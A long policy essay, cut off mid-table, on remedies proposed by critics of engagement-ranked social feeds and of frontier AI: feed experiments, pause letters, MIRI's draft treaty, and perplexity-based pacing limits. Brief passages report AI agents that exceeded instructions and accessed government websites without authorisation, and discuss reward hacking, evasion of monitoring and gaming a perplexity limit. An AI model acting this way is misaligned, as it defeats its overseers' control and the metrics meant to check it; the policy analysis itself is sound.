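Social media companies had been ranking posts for billions of people for years when their best-known critics set out what was wrong, whereas AI developers wrote their safety frameworks before any of the catastrophes they feared had happened. These critics all argue that a feed ranked by predicted clicks and reactions favours provocative posts, because people react to them. As a result, they say, users see more hostility, spend longer online than they would like and think worse of their political opponents.

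### What the critics prescribed

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff traced the problem to a business model in which companies record people's behaviour, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions to advertisers. She called for new laws and collective resistance, and later for governments to outlaw the trade in such predictions. Legislators could pass a ban, but they would first have to decide which products it covered and how to tell whether users were better off.

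Zuboff also appeared in *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary that brought the diagnosis to a mass audience. It relied mostly on former industry employees such as Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google. The interviewees wanted regulation, and one suggested taxing companies on the data they collect. Their most specific advice was that viewers turn off notifications, ignore YouTube's recommendations and keep phones out of the bedroom. This advice meets Peter Levine's test of giving an audience something it can do, but it leaves the ranking system unchanged.

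Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the company's internal documents to the press and testified to the US Senate in 2021. She wanted Congress to make platforms liable for their ranking decisions and to create a regulator with access to their data. She also advocated a return to chronological feeds, according to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*. This proposal was workable because a platform could make the change and measure the result. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, although the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

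### How an engagement ranker orders posts

For each post that a user might see, the ranking software estimates the probability of various reactions. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds the results:

score = (*w*₁ × probability of a like) + (*w*₂ × probability of a comment) + (*w*₃ × probability of a share).

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Real systems use many more predictions, but an invented example with three posts can show how much the ranking depends on the weights.

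| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Local news report | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first. If the company gives comments and shares more weight than likes, the insult comes first and the photo last, although nobody's tastes have changed. The company could also subtract a penalty for hostility. Suppose a classifier gives the insult a 0.70 probability of being hostile, the news report 0.05 and the photo 0.01. Subtracting these from the scores in the last column puts the news report first (0.50), then the photo (0.39) and the insult (0.16).

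The Washington Post reported in 2021, from documents Frances Haugen disclosed, that Facebook had once counted an "angry" reaction as worth five likes when ranking posts and later cut its weight to zero. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content.

Research on X, formerly Twitter, supports the claim that engagement ranking favours hostility. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users how they felt after reading individual posts. Posts selected by the engagement algorithm left them with a better opinion of their own political side and a worse one of the other side than posts from a chronological feed did. *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026) reports that a later study of 715 American users found that the algorithm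 promotes posts that make people angry, especially among Democrats. But these reactions may not last, and only an experiment that changes people's feeds for longer can show whether their attitudes change too.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

The largest test of Haugen's remedy took place around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

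Switching to a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). However, some of the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, as Iyer notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

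Uncivil posts fell by 43% on Facebook, from 3.2% of the feed to about 1.8%. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, and political content rose by 15%. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or affective polarisation (how much more people like their own party than the opposing one).

Two companion experiments also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. None of the eight attitudes it measured changed detectably.

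Despite these results, an experiment on X suggests that a feed algorithm can affect political views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 4,965 American users were paid to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. But people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not become less conservative.

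A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. Switching to a chronological feed afterwards may therefore not undo the effect. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because the 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. The experiment is evidence that ranking can influence political opinions, but not that it makes the parties' supporters dislike each other more, since neither switch changed affective polarisation.

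### Experiments that target hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), later published in Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence. The model labelled a post hostile if it had at least four of them. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. It did not delete anything, partly because of "censorship concerns", one of the researchers told Northeastern University.

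The 1,256 participants took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed their feeds for the last seven. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards. The reranking had no measurable effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

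Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This comparison makes the effect sound lasting, but the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The confidence interval also includes effects close to zero.

A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such changes last. Judges chose three new ranking algorithms from a competition, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Four of the algorithms were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news.

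On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own side. Two of the algorithms had statistically significant effects individually. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower if they contained insults or moral outrage (a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations). The other inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets across the political spectrum (a reduction of 0.044).

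These effects are small and uncertain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if the algorithms did nothing and the outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result at this level of significance about 40% of the time. The effects are more credible because all five algorithms had effects in the same direction, although they shared a control group, and because the effects were similar in size to those in earlier experiments. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially those who saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

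Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. A platform could apparently reduce hostility a little without losing much of its audience, at least on desktop computers.

### Why the narrower change did better

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and duration | Effect on affective polarisation | Platform's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
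| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | About 44,000, three months | None detected | Yes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377, three months | None detected | Yes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off | 4,965, seven weeks | None detected | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256, seven days | Opposing party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | No |
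| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386, six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | No |

A chronological feed removes the ranking but does not select for anything better. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased material from untrustworthy sources, so any benefits and harms may have cancelled out. The 43% cut in uncivil posts also removed only about 1.4 posts in every 100. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained political content, and hostile posts made up 10.6% of what they saw. Cutting exposure to those posts by 91% removed nearly 10 in every 100. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the difference in the share of posts removed is large enough to explain much of the difference in results.

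Guess and colleagues suggested further reasons, which Iyer summarises. Three months may have been too short, and participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on. Timing may also matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of months.

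None of these experiments could measure how ranking affects what people choose to post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that politicians, journalists and other users learn which messages spread and produce more of them, which changes what is available to everyone. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers would not change those incentives. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger benefits if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. This is plausible, but convenient for advocates of new rankings, because only a platform could test it. Stray and colleagues accept that new algorithms alone will not end long-standing polarisation, which partly addresses the writer Evgeny Morozov's objection to technical fixes for political problems.

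### Bridging-based ranking and Community Notes

Engagement ranking scores posts by how strongly people are likely to react to them. Bridging-based ranking favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree with each other, so a post that delights one party and infuriates the other should score badly, even though it can score well on engagement.

The best-known application is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections or explanations for misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The system instead fits each rating to an equation, which Wojcik and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the feature:

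predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ).

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. When only people on one side of that scale like a note, the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for the ratings. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is high only when people with different viewpoints find the note helpful, and X shows the note to everyone if *i*ₙ passes a threshold.

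Notes appear to slow the spread of misleading posts, but they often arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but the reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller because many people had already shared it. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai et al., 2024) found no significant overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts after X expanded the feature. The two results are compatible, since notes can work well on the posts they reach in time and still make little difference across the platform.

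Community Notes uses bridging to choose annotations, not to order the feed, and the evidence for bridging in feeds is weaker. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, moving up posts with "bridging" qualities significantly reduced polarisation only when the algorithm also moved down toxic ones, although the difference between the two versions was not significant. Another algorithm, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, had no significant effect. Both approaches relied on software to judge the text, not on ratings from people who disagree, so the method behind Community Notes remains untested in feeds.

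### What researchers can test without a platform's consent

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's permission, because the platform already let users choose between two feeds. Researchers used the browser extensions to test rankings that no company offered. But the extensions work only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also cannot search all of a platform's posts for better ones.

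Meta's cooperation gave Guess and colleagues control over feeds inside the apps and a much larger sample. Under the agreement, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that such partnerships are rare and selective, while platforms constantly run their own experiments but seldom disclose them.

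Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend experimenting on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds for ordinary users. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, explains that researchers can use every public post and randomly assign users to different algorithms. Researchers still have to attract users, and what works on Bluesky may not work on a much larger commercial platform. The company that owns a feed decides whether to adopt the result, unless a law or a court intervenes.

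### Laws and lawsuits over feed design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The first group of platforms had to comply from August 2023. The alternative version does not have to be chronological, so a platform could rank posts by their popularity among all users, which would still reward engagement.

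An option also helps only the people who choose it. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using X's default algorithmic feed, although they could switch at any time. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its non-profiled feeds easier to find and to stop returning users to the default.

American states have concentrated on children. Under a law California passed in 2024, platforms need a parent's consent to show minors "addictive feeds", which recommend posts based on a user's data. A technology industry group challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. The part that requires companies to estimate users' ages is due to take effect in January 2027. New York passed a similar law in 2024 and left its attorney general to write the detailed rules. These laws are stronger than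 the European option because they change the default for the people they cover.

Juries have also begun to consider feed design. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after campaigners had celebrated another verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Her case concerned the design of the services (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), which matters because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge upheld the $6 million verdict in June (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

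For companies of this size, $6 million in damages matters mainly as a warning about future cases. The award gives them a reason to change their products but does not establish which change would prevent the harm. The field experiments offer little guidance because they mostly measured adults' political attitudes, not children's mental health. Researchers could use California's law to fill that gap by comparing 17-year-olds, whom it covers, with 18-year-olds, whom it does not. They could survey both groups about sleep and mood without the platforms' help, but they would need the platforms' records to see which feeds the teenagers had used.

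## Calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence

Since 2023, campaigners have asked for work on the most capable AI systems to stop. Their demand is easy to understand, but no one has had both the power and the will to carry it out. A social media company can change its feed, and a court can order it to, but nobody has comparable authority over AI development worldwide. A developer can stop its own training runs but not its rivals', and a government can bind only the companies within its reach.

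### Four appeals

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to end all AI research or withdraw existing products.

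The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it. In the FAQs, the institute said the limit covered models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a small, well-trained model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have applied the size test either.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, which probably made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the March letter.

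In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought a temporary pause would not be enough, and wanted governments to ban further progress towards superintelligence, put powerful computer chips under international monitoring, and be prepared to destroy a data centre in a country that refused to comply.

The Future of Life Institute also moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its announcement of an October 2025 statement, gives two conditions for lifting the ban. Most scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to strongly support building it.

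| Appeal | Who should act | What they should do | Until when | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI developers, or governments if they refuse | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not specified |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | No end point | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Governments, by treaty | Ban progress towards superintelligence | No fixed date | Monitoring of chips |
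| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |

The March 2023 letter came closest to a workable intervention, because each developer could have stopped its own training. But the pause would have ended after a set time, whether or not anyone had made the next models safer. The October 2025 conditions are more sensible, although nobody has defined how many scientists make a consensus. Public support is easier to measure. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reports that 64% of people in a poll released with the statement thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. Such a poll does not show how many would still support a ban if it delayed medicines or gave another country an advantage.

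### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from MIRI's governance researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how governments could stop anyone from building a superintelligence, whereas the institute's earlier mathematical work was meant to show developers how to build a safe one. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications.

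The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to be declared to the coalition and monitored, and smaller ones would remain unrestricted. A separate, lower limit covers further training of an existing model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the maximum. California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶ operations and does not prohibit the training.

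To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Owners would have to move into registered facilities any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip in 2023). Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what the facilities used them for.

A rough calculation shows why the draft can ignore smaller groups. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of this, 16 chips manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second, and reaching the limit takes

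10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. The same chips would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days, so a small hidden cluster could do some undeclared training but not a prohibited run in any useful time.

A country that broke the rules would face escalating penalties, from economic sanctions to sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The threat of force is the most contentious part of the plan. It would have to be credible against a nuclear power, and a false accusation could start the kind of conflict the agreement is supposed to prevent.

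### Rivalry, efficiency and hidden chips

The best-known objection to such a plan is that the United States and China do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues accept this and make verification central to the agreement so that neither side has to rely on the other's word. But verification helps only governments that already want a deal, and the researchers concede that the political will for one does not yet exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt partly because, he says, authoritarian states "must not" build advanced AI first. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House has taken a much smaller step by establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

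More efficient training would also weaken the agreement. If a new method cut the computing needed for a model by a factor of 20, someone could train the equivalent of GPT-4 without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the right place to intervene, but inspectors would find it far harder to detect banned research than to count chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

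Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but that further advances could undermine it. That danger has probably grown since then. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes efficiency gains are "one very large component" of the recent acceleration in AI research.

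A country might also hide chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity, so new facilities are hard to conceal. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace. In the calculation above, 200 hidden groups of 16 chips could together reach the limit in about nine days if they worked as one machine. Slow connections between the sites would make this take considerably longer, though better methods of distributed training would reduce the delay. Inspectors would therefore need records of past sales and help from whistleblowers as well as a list of known facilities.

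### Whether any developer paused

No leading developer paused after the March 2023 letter. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, nevertheless told the Guardian in September 2023 that the letter had had more impact than he expected. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and an AI safety summit that Britain was about to host.

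No government has adopted the ban proposed in the October 2025 statement either. Soon after its release, the Future of Life Institute reported in a newsletter that the statement had more than 15,000 signatures and had been covered by news organisations around the world. Signatures and coverage are signs of attention, which is only the first step in the campaign's theory of change.

Developers did pause in 2026, but after incidents involving their own models. In August, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks after the breach at Hugging Face and the tests of Astra. In September, it again paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't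 quite meet the bar".

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delays are real, but each company set its own conditions for resuming. Outsiders also have trouble telling why a company has stopped. After OpenAI's August announcement, *急踩刹车*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported that online commentators suspected companies might start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs (Liu, 2026).

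### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from models that were too weak to act or deceive coherently. He argues that today's models would give researchers plenty to study in an extra year or two. Critics could reply that a company selling the most capable models has always had a reason to think the time to slow down comes later.

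Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. He then wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He concedes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. A company that wants a joint slowdown may therefore be unable to arrange one.

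His November essay also proposes legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The rule makes clear who must wait and when the wait begins, and an evaluator with access to the company could check the dates. Nobody has shown that two weeks, or even 90 days, is long enough to find a dangerous flaw.

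In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a political scientist who studies the technology industry, doubts that voluntary checks will work. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties.

The first results show that secrecy is another difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying that the evidence might help competitors. If a company that invited the inspectors keeps so much secret, rival governments would probably reveal even less to each other.

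### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure in November 2026. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Suppose a text consists of *N* word fragments, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the fragments that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*].

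A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models score lower. The quantity in square brackets is the pretraining loss, which carries the same information.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance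 or a penalty for breaking the rules.

In May 2023, a week before the extinction statement, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. They also wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits for such systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The 2026 plan adds a measure that several companies could calculate.

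Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the response, Kaplan's examples were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137 on a composite measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

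A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text. The model could still be extremely capable, and it would satisfy any limit of this kind. An auditor would spot this trick, but detecting subtler ones would require inspecting the training data and methods.

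Kaplan's third concern is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could increase the risk of misalignment through reward hacking. Kaplan therefore also wants developers to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share many of these doubts but still favour a limit. They worry most that researchers would keep inventing better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If a company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in AI ability. They think the time gained would probably be worth this risk and that a reasonable outside body could amend the standard as companies found loopholes. They would prefer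 to restrict the new methods too, but that would require inspecting ideas, a problem MIRI's draft also faces.

### The Manchester Compact

A government could supply the authority that the companies lack. On the day Altman and Brockman published their plan, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI, as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records. Burnham wants to secure a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

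The G20 is a promising place to negotiate because the United States and China belong to it. Burnham has also said that governments rather than companies should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). But the G20 cannot pass laws, and its members usually issue joint declarations that each country is free to ignore.

| Proposal | Who would act | Measure | What would trigger a stop |
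|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Anthropic now, all frontier developers if it becomes law | Days before a new model helps to build the next | Each new frontier model |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, by agreement | Perplexity, with other measurements | A limit not yet set, depending on whether people can still monitor the models |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

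Each proposal supplies something the letters lacked, but none is complete. Combining them would help, with governments requiring the limits and outside evaluators measuring compliance. But someone would still have to decide when monitoring was good enough for development to continue. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's safety techniques and thinks nobody can yet show reliably that they would hold up in more capable models. Read strictly, that assessment would justify stopping development now, which none of the three proposals requires.

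### Warnings as a way to widen political debate

Supporters can argue that nobody expected the letters to stop AI development directly, and that a public warning succeeds if it makes politicians willing to consider measures they would previously have dismissed. David Greenberg similarly conceded that *The Jungle* helped to bring about change without offering a plan. An extreme demand can also make a milder one look reasonable, which scholars of social movements call a radical flank effect. Amodei emphasises that slowing down "does not mean halting", and in November he called a halt "infeasible and undesirable". A developer proposing legal limits on the speed of AI development might have seemed radical if nobody had been asking for a ban.

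The order of events fits this account. In November 2023, eight months after the first letter, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in Britain that recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By late 2026, the heads of two leading developers were asking for limits, and a prime minister had made human control of AI a priority for the G20.

But the letters may not have caused these changes. The March 2023 signatories quoted an earlier statement by OpenAI that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing used for new models, so the company had accepted the idea in principle before the letter asked for a pause. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress in AI and the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the possibility of a joint pause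 with rival companies in September 2026, after resignations and warnings from former researchers. Constantin also mentions an earlier call in July, involving 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies. Employees can put pressure on a developer that outside signatories cannot, because the company needs them to build its models.

No published study appears to have measured the letters' effect on politicians. Researchers could compare bills and speeches from before and after each letter, and check whether politicians who mentioned it later proposed stricter measures than similar colleagues who did not. This would still not separate a letter's effect from that of news published in the same weeks. In a better test, campaigners would brief a randomly chosen half of a legislature's members on the case for a ban, and researchers would compare the two groups' questions, amendments and votes over the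 following year.

Negotiations over the Manchester Compact could provide further evidence. If early drafts contained only reporting and independent checks, and governments added limits on training after campaigners pressed for them, officials' notes might show whose arguments they were responding to. If the limits were added only after another serious incident, the incident would be the more likely cause, although the letters might still explain why officials had a proposal ready.

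## Whether critics should have to propose interventions

The signatories of the pause letters left others to work out how a pause would operate. Scholars and technology critics already disagreed about whether someone who identifies a harm must also propose a way to reduce it, or whether a warning is enough. Greenberg's essay on disappointing last chapters can support either side, since an author could respond by writing a better last chapter or by omitting that chapter.

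### Diagnosis as a complete contribution

People who think a diagnosis is enough point out that finding a fault and repairing it take different skills. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti divides AI ethics by the work people do. Some researchers ask whether a system's purpose or output conflicts with values such as privacy and fairness. Others change the system's data or design so that it respects those values. A third group studies how a system and its surroundings affect each other, such as how software changes the relationship between doctors and patients. A philosopher can argue that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them without knowing how to write a program that provides one. Ratti thinks nobody can currently claim expertise in all three kinds of work, and that critics often fault one kind of AI ethics for missing the goals of another.

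Fixing a harmful system also requires the power to change it. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors of facial analysis software, but only the companies could release a better version. Even inside a company, Ratti notes, someone who wants to change a product has to persuade colleagues, especially if the change would reduce profits. Ruster, who reviewed research on responsible AI at the Australian National University, lists "power to act" as one of four common barriers. If critics had to propose a remedy, the companies that control the technology would face much less criticism.

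But this division of labour helps only if somebody continues the work after the diagnosis. Most of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied led to no recorded remedy or reform. A diagnosis can meet every scholarly standard and still omit what an engineer or official would need to fix the problem, such as which part of the system causes the harm. The hospital study would have been useful even without its retrained models, because it traced the bias to one variable. If it had shown only that Black patients received less help, the manufacturer would have had to guess the cause.

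### How a demand for fixes can distort the diagnosis

Other critics think that asking for a fix can make the diagnosis worse. Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) popularised the term "solutionism" for the habit of treating complicated social situations as neat problems that technology can solve. Morozov argues that solutionists settle on an answer before they have properly investigated the problem. Critics who must offer a remedy may do the same, and report mainly the harms they know how to fix.

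In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five related mistakes, or "traps", in research on fair algorithms.

| Trap | The mistake |
|---|---|
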